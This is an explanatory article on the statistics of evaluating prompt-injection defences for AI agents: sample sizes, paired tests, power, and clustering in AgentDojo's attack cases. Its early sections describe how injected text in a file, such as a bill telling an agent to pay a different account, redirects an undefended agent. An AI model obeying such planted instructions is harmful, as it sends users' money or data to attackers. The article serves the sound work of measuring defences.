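# How Many Agent Tasks Are Needed to Claim a Safety-Capability Trade-off

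## What a trade-off claim compares and where its uncertainty comes from

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading email, moving money, editing files or booking a hotel. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus its scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and feeds back the results. Developers can defend an agent by changing the model, for example by retraining it to ignore suspicious instructions, or by changing the scaffold, for example by adding a filter. Either way, a trade-off claim compares the defended agent with the undefended agent, which is the same agent without the safety measure.

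Researchers make that comparison on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. A run is one attempt at one task, though people also use the word for one pass through the whole benchmark. The task success rate, which many papers call utility, is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly. The attack success rate is the share of staged attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A trade-off claim is the claim that a defence lowers both rates, making the agent safer but worse at its work.

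### How one defence can lower both rates

Most of these attacks are prompt injections. An agent usually receives its developer's instructions and outside data as one stream of text, according to the *Technical Blog* (2025) of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in an email, a file or a web page, and the agent may follow them.

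A user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, but an attacker has added a line telling the agent to send money to a different account first. Without a defence, the agent obeys the added line. With a defence, a classifier reads everything the tools return and stops the agent when the text looks like an instruction. The classifier catches the attacker's line, so the attack success rate goes down. But it also stops the agent from paying a bill that no attacker has altered, because "please transfer the amount below by Friday" is an instruction too. That bill goes unpaid, so the task success rate also goes down.

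The loss is plausible but not guaranteed, so researchers have to measure it for each defence. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that one such detector raised too many false alarms, while several other defences in the same test increased task success.

A trade-off claim combines two results, a safety gain and a capability loss, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose the attack success rate falls from 50% to 10% over 629 attack cases, and the task success rate falls from 80% to 74% over 100 tasks. If all cases and tasks are independent, the safety gain is 40 points with a margin of error of about 5, and the capability loss is 6 points with a margin of about 12. The gain would still be clear if its true margin were several times larger, but the loss might be zero. Readers will tend to believe both numbers equally when a paper reports them in the same sentence.

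### AgentDojo

Many trade-off claims are based on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four working environments, each with its own tools and dummy data: an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a suite of user tasks, which are the ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Every pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same suite is one attack case. The table's counts for the original release come from Debenedetti and colleagues, who built the benchmark, and those for version 1.2.1 come from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a trained defence.

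| Suite | User tasks, 2024 | Injection tasks, 2024 | Attack cases, 2024 | Attack cases, v1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Each user task has a function that inspects the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run, then returns yes or no for whether the agent succeeded. A similar function checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

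The benchmark measures task success without an attack, task success during an attack, and attack success. Task success without an attack is the cleaner measure for the capability side of a trade-off claim, because an attack can make a task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents a case in which the injected text replaced the contents of the bill the user wanted paid, so no agent could have completed the task, with or without a defence.

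Results reported on AgentDojo can come from different sets of cases. The benchmark grew from 629 attack cases in 2024 to 949 in version 1.2.1, entirely because eight injection tasks were added to the Workspace suite. Workspace's share of the attack cases rose from 38% to 59%, so overall attack success rates from the two versions weight the suites differently. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a re-implementation for another evaluation framework, lists 20 Slack user tasks instead of 21 and by default replaces Workspace with an enlarged suite of 42 user tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) omits Workspace because its agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of those cases, which leaves 57 user tasks by the original counts.

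The success checks have changed as well. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* list several repairs, including one to a security check that could mark an attack as failed when the model had carried it out. CAISI fixed further bugs in its own copy of the benchmark and, according to the catalogue entry *agentdojo inspect*, removed some low-quality tasks. Most of the fixes went back into the original benchmark, so a defended agent tested this year may not have faced the same test as an undefended agent whose score was copied from a 2024 table.

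### Three sources of uncertainty

The choice of tasks could explain the fall from 80% to 74%. Someone else would have written a different hundred office tasks, and the classifier that has trouble with bills would score worse on a benchmark with more bills. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) divides the variance of single-run scores into shares for tasks, agent configurations, run-to-run noise and the interaction between configuration and task. The interaction is a problem when testing a defence because it remains even when both agents attempt the same tasks. Difficulty that affects both agents equally cancels out, but a defence may cause failures on a few tasks and not affect the others.

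Chance variation between runs can also produce a gap. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing nothing between runs. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The spread persisted at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word. A benchmark with a fifth as many tasks averages out less of this noise. Attack results vary in the same way. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five injection tasks instead of one, average attack success rose from 57% to 80%.

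Uncertainty also comes from incidental settings, which are details of the test that nobody regards as part of the agent, the attack or the defence. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) examines several, including the order in which a program lists the agent's tools and Python's hash seed, a number that can determine such orders. On AgentDojo, the seed changes what the agent sees in 35 of 726 cases. Fixing the seed makes repeated runs agree, which looks like precision, but the result still depends on the arbitrary value chosen. Repeating the test with the same seed cannot reveal that influence.

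The wording of a tool's name and description can change task success by as much as the losses that papers attribute to defences. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an AgentDojo agent with no added defence. Adding threatening words to the name and description of an ordinary tool lowered task success by 5.36 points on the tasks that needed the tool, and changed attack success by half a point. The software that runs the benchmark may matter too. Inspect Evals reports an attack success rate of 31.4% for GPT-4o, against 47.7% in the original results, with task success almost unchanged at 69%. Part of that gap may come from the newer injection tasks rather than the software.

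### Reading 80 against 74

Suppose the undefended agent solved 80 of 100 tasks and the defended agent solved 74, with one run each. We first treat the two results as if they came from separate sets of tasks.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval runs from about 72% to 88% for the undefended agent and from about 65% to 83% for the defended agent. The trade-off claim depends on the interval for the difference between them, which runs from a loss of about 18 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The data are therefore consistent with a defence that greatly harms performance and with one that slightly improves it.

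The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the defence made no difference. Here it is about 0.31, well above the 0.05 threshold below which researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant. This does not show that the defence is harmless, because a study this small would often miss a real loss. Nor does it mean that the defence has a 31% chance of being harmless.

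Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the true rates were exactly 80% and 74%, a comparison with 100 tasks on each side would reach significance about 17% of the time. It would do so only when the observed gap was nearly 12 points or more, about twice the true gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating power before commissioning an evaluation, when it is still possible to add tasks.

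The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. With 100 tasks on each side and a baseline rate of 80%, it is about 18 points. Few agent papers state this figure, and it is easy to get wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports 8 to 10 points for a design with 144 tasks and three repetitions, and notes that an earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points, which did not follow from its own formula.

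Both agents usually attempt the same 100 tasks, and their total scores are then not enough to show whether the difference between them is statistically significant. If the undefended agent scores 80% and the defended agent 74%, the defended agent may have failed six tasks that the undefended agent solved, with the same result on every other task. A test that compares the agents task by task then gives a p-value of 0.03. The scores would be the same if the defended agent had lost sixteen tasks and gained ten others, but the p-value would be 0.33.

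### These tasks, or tasks like them

All of this depends on what the percentages are meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those.

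Accuracy on a fixed benchmark and performance on similar tasks in general need different error bars, because only the second depends on which tasks happened to be chosen as the sample. For example, an agent that always solves 60 of 100 tasks, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 28 half the time has a benchmark accuracy of 74%. A single run estimates that accuracy with a margin of error of about 5 points, all of it from the 28 unstable tasks. The margin is nearly 9 points when the same run is used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general, because another 100 tasks could include more or fewer easy ones. Running each task ten times reduces the first margin to under 2 points but the second only to about 7.

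Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of tasks. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the publication, notes such pairs among the models tested. The usual textbook formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also show that mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each item, can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require further assumptions.

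Most trade-off claims are about the wider population of tasks, whether or not that was intended. "The defence reduces utility by six points" is advice to someone deciding whether to install it, whose agent will never process AgentDojo's dummy bills. The wider error bar is therefore the right one, but even it may understate the uncertainty. It assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample of the work people give to agents, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo's tasks by hand to cover a diverse range of scenarios.

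AgentDojo's published intervals show how easily the wrong margin of error can be reported. Debenedetti and colleagues give GPT-4o's task success without attacks as 69.00%, plus or minus 3.61 points. The textbook formula for a 95% margin gives 3.61 for 629 independent trials, but the benchmark has only 97 different user tasks, and 97 trials at the same rate would give a margin of about 9 points. Inspect Evals reports 68.8% plus or minus 4.8 for the same model. The 4.8 matches a single standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) for 96 tasks, so the 95% margin is again about 9 points. *Render Before Reading* (2026) measured attack-free task success on 130 pairs of user task and attacker goal with the injections removed, so the same user task may appear several times, and the 130 trials include at most 97 different tasks.

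## Calculating the number of tasks a given loss requires

Suppose the undefended agent and the defended agent each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A task scores +1 if only the undefended agent solves it, −1 if only the defended agent solves it, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The observed loss is the average of the 100 scores.

Only the discordant tasks, which one agent solves and the other does not, are evidence for or against the defence, however many tasks score 0. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, therefore uses the number of discordant items as the effective sample size of a paired comparison. The tasks that score 0 still affect the size of the loss, since losing six tasks is a loss of six percentage points with 100 tasks but only one with 600.

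Let d be the share of tasks that are discordant and L the true loss, both written as fractions. The squared score is 1 for a discordant task and 0 for any other, so the average squared score is d and the variance of the scores is d − L². Wang (2025) derives the same expression in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The standard error of the observed loss over n tasks is √((d − L²)/n).

In the earlier example of a fall from 80% to 74%, if 16 tasks were lost and 10 gained, d is 0.26 and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 4. If 6 tasks were lost and none gained, d is 0.06 and the interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to about 11.

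### From a loss to a number of tasks

Anyone planning a comparison has to choose L, the smallest loss worth detecting, and guess d. If the defence made no difference, the observed loss would vary around zero with a standard error of √(d/n), and a test at the 0.05 level would call it significant beyond 1.96 of those standard errors. If the true loss is L, the observed loss varies around L instead, with the slightly smaller standard error √((d − L²)/n). For 80% power, L has to lie 0.84 of these smaller standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. That gives

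L = 1.96√(d/n) + 0.84√((d − L²)/n)

and, solved for n,

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − L²)]² / L².

For small losses, the required number of tasks is close to 7.84d/L², where d is the discordant share and L is the loss. Halving the loss therefore quadruples the number of tasks, while halving the discordant share halves it.

The table gives the number of tasks needed for 80% power, rounded to the nearest task. The last column shows how many tasks each agent would need if the two agents attempted separate sets of tasks and the undefended agent solved 80% of its tasks.

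| True loss | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 | Separate sets, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,958 | 3,918 | 5,878 | 6,502 |
| 5 points | 311 | 625 | 938 | 1,093 |
| 10 points | 76 | 154 | 233 | 293 |
| 20 points | impossible | 37 | 56 | 81 |

One cell is impossible because a loss cannot exceed the discordant share. If the agents differ on 10% of tasks, the defence can cause a loss of at most 10 percentage points.

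*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a simpler version of the formula, with d − L² under both square roots. It gives 619 and 149 tasks instead of the table's 625 and 154, a difference far smaller than the one that uncertainty about d makes.

Solving the formula for L with the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo's original release gives a minimum detectable effect of about 9 points at d = 0.1, 13 points at d = 0.2 and 15 points at d = 0.3. A true loss of 5 or 6 points is well below all three.

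These figures assume that the tasks are independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that tasks that share a template or an environment carry less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. For such tasks, the required number is the figure for independent tasks multiplied by the design effect.

### Guessing the discordant share

Earlier results for similar agents are the best guide to d. If there are none, d can be estimated with Wang's rule of thumb, which is based on comparisons of more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate of either model. That gives 0.16 at a success rate of 80% and 0.21 at 69%, GPT-4o's score on AgentDojo. Adding L² to the variance gives d, so 0.2 is a reasonable starting value.

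Run-to-run variance produces discordant tasks even when the defence does nothing, so d can be much larger than readers might expect for two agents that usually share the same underlying model. The agent described earlier, which solved each of 28 of its 100 tasks only half the time, would get different results on 14 of them on average between two runs, so d would be 0.14 even without a defence.

In the video audit, one group of comparisons had low discordant shares, from 2.5% to 7.5%. A gain of 3.0 points in that group was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points elsewhere from the same number of questions. By contrast, *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, compares agents on 45 scenarios. Its minimum detectable effect is about 18.5 points if 10 scenarios are discordant and 42.4 points if all 45 are.

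If a paper publishes the number of tasks lost and the number gained for each comparison, readers can calculate d, the standard error and the p-value.

### What pairing saves

At d = 0.2, the paired design needs 625 tasks to detect a 5-point loss from 80%, and the unpaired design needs 1,093 for each agent. The paired design needs fewer only because both agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on 35% of tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

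Kotawala measured the saving on 40 comparisons between five language models across four question sets. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, and the ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39.

The saving is also easy to miscalculate. Many calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, so users may try to correct the result by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models. With success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this method gives 515 questions with three common tools, but the right answer is 1,028. The tools base the sample size on the variance of one model's score, but the comparison requires the variance of the difference between the two models' scores.

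Readers who have only the total scores must use the unpaired calculation, even if the researchers ran both agents on the same tasks. With 97 tasks and a baseline of 80%, the minimum detectable effect is then about 18 points instead of 13.

### More tasks or more runs

Running each task several times also reduces uncertainty, but only part of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the paired difference into two parts. The task part, ω², is the variation from task to task in how much the defence changes the probability of success. The run part is the chance variation in each agent's result on a given task, written σ²_A for one agent and σ²_B for the other. With K runs of every task by each agent, the variance of the average difference is

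[ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K] / n.

Adding tasks shrinks every term in the brackets, but adding runs shrinks only the run term, so the variance approaches ω²/n as K grows.

Two imaginary defences that each lower the success rate by 6 points illustrate what ω² means. A filter that always blocks the 6% of tasks involving bills, and affects no others, has an ω² of 0.056. Detecting the loss with 80% power takes about 123 tasks, even with unlimited runs of each task, because a smaller sample may happen to contain too few tasks involving bills. A long safety instruction that lowers the probability of success by 6 points on every task has an ω² of zero, so enough repetitions of a small set of tasks would reveal the loss.

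The table shows the minimum detectable effect, in percentage points, for 97 tasks when the variance of a one-run difference is 0.2. This effect is approximately 2.8 times the standard error.

| Share of one-run variance from tasks | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.7 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 12.7 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 12.7 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Wang's measurements are closer to the lower rows. In most comparisons between models, the run part of the variance was larger than the task part. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from runs, so the task share of the variance was below 20%. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, for a model at 50% accuracy, a gap must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired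 one, and 2 to 4 points once many runs have averaged out the run part.

That is encouraging, but the models compared were good or bad at broadly the same questions. A defence can act on a narrow group of tasks, as the bill filter does, and its task share could then be much higher. One run per task isn't enough to tell which row applies, because a single run mixes the two parts.

Miller gives a worked example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly sets ω² to 1/9. Its own assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. The advice still holds, because the example also assumes no run-to-run variance, and any such variance would raise the number. In a second example that includes this variance, increasing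 the runs per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect for 198 questions from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Lowering the model's temperature can remove the run part without extra runs, but Miller advises against it. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes exactly 0 or 1. This removes the run part but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce that variance.

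Counting repeated runs as extra tasks can seriously understate the standard error. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error for performance on similar tasks was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave 2.5 points, too small by a factor of 2.93. Adding runs shrinks the mistaken figure further, even though the evidence still comes from 20 tasks.

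With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang describes two models, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and one that does so 61% of the time. Enough repetitions would distinguish them with confidence, but judging whether a one-point loss matters requires a non-inferiority margin fixed in advance.

### The exact McNemar test and its floor

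The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few discordant tasks. The exact McNemar test avoids the approximation. It ignores tasks on which both agents had the same result and checks whether chance could plausibly explain how the discordant tasks split between losses and gains. If the defence makes no difference, each discordant task is equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

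Suppose there are m discordant tasks and the defended agent fails all of them. The p-value is the probability that m fair coins land all heads or all tails, which is 2 × (1/2)^m. Five tasks give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant tasks, all in one direction. In a benchmark of n tasks, an observed gap smaller than 6/n therefore cannot be significant. For 97 tasks, the minimum is 6.2 points, so a 4-point loss from one run cannot be significant, whatever the per-task data.

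The number of tasks the defended agent must lose for a significant result rises quickly with the number it gains. If it gains one task, it must lose eight; if it gains five, it must lose fifteen; and if it gains ten, it must lose twenty-three. On 97 tasks, those are net losses of 7.2, 10.3 and 13.4 percentage points.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculated the floor for seven agent benchmarks. They also used the disagreements they observed between real agents to simulate the true gap each benchmark would need for 80% power.

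| Benchmark | Tasks | Floor (points) | True gap for 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst of 32 agent runs were 15.2 points apart, less than the floor, so the test could not find a significant difference between any two of them. A gap above the floor can still be too small to detect reliably. On GAIA's 165 tasks, a gap of 3.6 points could in principle be significant, but two agents so often each solve tasks the other fails that only gaps of more than 13 points can be detected reliably.

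A study at the floor has little power, even when every change is in the same direction. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested methods for correcting a model's answers on 60 tasks, where the floor is 10 points. An improvement that truly helped on 5% of tasks and harmed none would have had a 7.9% chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% would have required 157 tasks.

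Sethi also found that one of these comparisons could not have reached significance. The methods could only replace wrong answers, and the model had given only four wrong answers out of 60. Correcting all four would have produced a p-value of 0.125. The same limit applies in reverse to a defence that can only block actions, because it can cause failures only on tasks that the undefended agent solves. If a weak agent solves only five tasks in a suite, even a defence that makes it fail all five will not show a significant loss.

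In the middle range, the exact test and the formula agree well. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, calculates that detecting a 3:1 split among discordant pairs with 80% power takes about 30 such pairs. A 10-point loss at d = 0.2 produces this split, with 15% of tasks lost and 5% gained. Since 20% of tasks are discordant, getting 30 discordant pairs takes about 150 tasks, compared with 154 from the formula.

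The exact test is slightly conservative, however. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, it had a median power of 76% at sample sizes chosen for 80% power, compared with 79% for the approximate test. The choice of test occasionally determines whether a difference is statistically significant. For two models 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, the approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054.

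### Confidence intervals on small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also relies on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

They tested it on simulated data, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

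Many of the normal interval's problems occur at rates near 0% and 100%. If an agent solves 20 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, the interval runs from 86% to 104%. If it solves all 21, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Security results are often near these extremes. If a defence stops all 144 attacks in the Banking suite, the normal interval for the attack success rate is 0% to 0%.

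For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate consistent with the observed result. It runs from 77% to 99% for 20 successes out of 21, and from 0% to 2.6% for no successful attacks out of 144, if the attacks are independent. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely also performed well.

In the simulations, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference between two agents on the same tasks did badly on small sets of tasks. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation that allows for the correlation between the agents, and it includes code for it.

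The same problem arises when two agents have identical results on every task. The observed difference and its standard error are both zero, which wrongly implies that the defence certainly causes no loss. Sethi uses a simple bound for this case. If n independent tasks show no disagreement, the true discordant share is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For 97 tasks that is 3%, so a loss of up to 3 points remains possible.

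This matters less for larger benchmarks. Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% means the interval is about a tenth too narrow, which is a minor error in a comparison of 97 tasks with rates near 70% or 80%. Ignoring the pairing, or counting runs as tasks, causes much larger errors. The normal interval is a poor choice for AgentDojo's separate suites, which have 16 to 40 user tasks each.

### Several comparisons at once

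Papers on defences rarely test only one. If a paper compares ten harmless defences with the undefended agent in independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one defence shows a significant change at the 0.05 level.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose five defences have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first two are below their thresholds of 0.010 and 0.0125. The third is above its threshold of 0.0167, so the method stops there and the last three results are not significant.

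Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of tasks each comparison needs. With five defences, the strictest threshold is 0.01, and detecting a 5-point loss at d = 0.2 takes about 931 tasks instead of 625. The smallest loss the exact test can detect, when no tasks are gained, rises from six tasks to eight, or 8.2 points on 97 tasks. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala finds that correction multiplies the required number of items by 2.11 and raises the number of model pairs with too few questions for their observed gap from 11 to 14.

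The choice of correction method can change the results considerably. On the 48 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, Srinivasan and Menzies found no significant difference between the agents in 36.9% of pairs without correction, 40.1% with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, and 62.6% with Bonferroni. Their main analysis used Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false positive.

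Large samples can make up for a stricter threshold. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that language models do not mention, used a corrected threshold of about 0.001 and typically 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs. The paper gives a minimum detectable effect of 4 to 5 points at a discordant share of 20%. The formula above gives 4.1 points for 2,000 pairs and 5.8 for 1,000, so the upper end of the paper's range is a little optimistic.

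A trade-off claim about one defence involves two tests, one for attack success and one for task success. It does not need this correction because both tests must be significant, so a false positive in one is not enough to establish the claim. The correction is needed when researchers test many defences or suites and highlight the significant comparisons. They should decide which comparisons to group for the correction before they see the p-values.

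### Why small studies exaggerate the losses they detect

Suppose a defence causes a true loss of 5 points, d is 0.2, and a researcher tests it on 97 tasks. The observed loss must exceed 8.9 points to be significant, which happens about 19% of the time. Every significant loss is therefore at least 1.8 times the true loss, and the average significant loss is 11.4 points, more than twice the true loss. With 625 tasks, the average significant loss is 5.6 points, because most results near the true value pass the threshold.

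The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to statistically significant results, and it can occur without any error or dishonesty by the researcher. If five teams each tested this defence on 97 tasks, one would typically find a significant loss. If only that team published a trade-off claim, the literature would contain a single estimate of about 11 points.

Exaggerated estimates also lead later studies to use too few tasks. A team that takes the published 11.4 points as the true loss will calculate that 118 tasks are enough for 80% power. If the true loss is 5 points, 118 tasks give only about 23% power, so the replication will probably fail to detect the loss, and readers may wrongly conclude that the defence causes none.

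Kotawala's resolution ratio is a quick check on whether a study has enough items. It divides the number of items in the study by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. A result with a p-value just under 0.05 has a ratio of about one half. Even if the true loss equaled the observed loss, a repeat of the same size would be significant only about half the time. When a small study finds a barely significant loss, the true loss is probably smaller.

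## Test cases that share a task or an environment

The sample sizes above assume that each task provides independent evidence, but AgentDojo's attack cases overlap. The 629 cases in the original release reuse 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, so many of them succeed or fail for the same reason. In the Banking suite, the request to pay a bill appears in nine cases, one for each attacker goal. If the agent gives up before it opens the bill that contains the attacker's text, all nine attacks fail, but these failures show only that the agent did not open one file.

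The Banking suite pairs each of its 16 user tasks with each of its 9 attacker goals, which gives 144 attack cases. Each case shares its user task with 8 others and its attacker goal with 15 others. Statisticians call this a crossed design, and the other three suites have the same structure.

Sharing an attacker's goal can matter as much as sharing a user task. One goal in the Travel suite is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, often because the agent did only one of the two. The attack success rate includes this single finding about one goal as 20 failed attacks.

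### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, measures how similar the results within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are the user tasks. If r is 0, the cases are as good as independent. If r is 1, all the cases built on a user task have the same result. With m cases per cluster, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r

and dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective number of independent cases.

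AgentDojo has 629 cases across 97 user tasks, or about 6.5 per task. For an illustrative correlation of 0.5 among cases that share a task, the design effect is 1 + 5.5 × 0.5 = 3.75, so the 629 cases provide about as much information as 168 independent ones. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect. Debenedetti and colleagues report GPT-4o's attack success rate as 47.7%, plus or minus 3.9 points, which is the standard margin for 629 independent trials. The table shows that margin at other correlations.

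| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective cases | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 629 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 406 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.65 | 237 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 168 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 4.85 | 130 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 6.50 | 97 | 10.0 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for repeated attempts at the same task. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated workplaces, found a correlation of 0.48 in its pilot. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.30 to 0.77 on the GAIA benchmark, depending on model and difficulty level. Attack cases that share a user task differ in the attacker's goal, so their correlation may be lower for attack success. It is probably higher for task success during an attack, because the user's request and the success check are the same.

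Even a low correlation within clusters greatly reduces the effective sample size when the clusters are large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

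These effective sample sizes are good enough for judging a published margin but not for exact tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the design effect approximates a variance, so using an effective sample size in a formula for independent yes-or-no trials is only a rough method.

Each additional attacker goal increases the effective number of cases by less than the one before. With 97 user tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number cannot exceed 97/0.5, or 194, however many goals there are. Version 1.2.1 has 949 cases built from the same 97 user tasks, and the formula gives an effective number of 176.

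Even that figure is too high, because the formula works best when clusters are of similar size. In version 1.2.1, each Workspace task appears in 14 cases and each Slack task in 5. For unequal clusters, a better value of m is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of cases. With this value, the original release has 162 effective cases and version 1.2.1 has 155. The 320 additional cases made the overall attack success rate slightly less precise as an estimate for new user tasks, because they gave 40 of the 97 tasks more weight. They do add evidence about a wider range of attacker goals.

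This matters for any paper that measures capability loss during attacks. Detecting a 5-point loss takes 625 independent tasks when 20% of them are discordant, so 629 attack cases would be just enough if they were independent. If the differences between the two agents have a correlation of 0.5 within user tasks, the minimum detectable effect rises from 5.0 to 9.6 points. Adding more attacker goals to the same user tasks would not bring it down to 5, however many were added.

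### Clustered standard errors

Researchers who have the result of every case do not need to guess r. Miller gives a clustered standard error that they can calculate directly:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of [Σ over cases in the cluster of (s − s̄)]² )

Here s is the score of a case, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of cases. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. For example, a user task might appear in six cases on a benchmark where half of all attacks succeed. If all six attacks succeed, the deviations add up to 3 and the cluster contributes 9 to the sum. The ordinary formula squares the six deviations separately, so they would contribute only 1.5. If three attacks succeed and three fail, the deviations cancel and the cluster contributes nothing.

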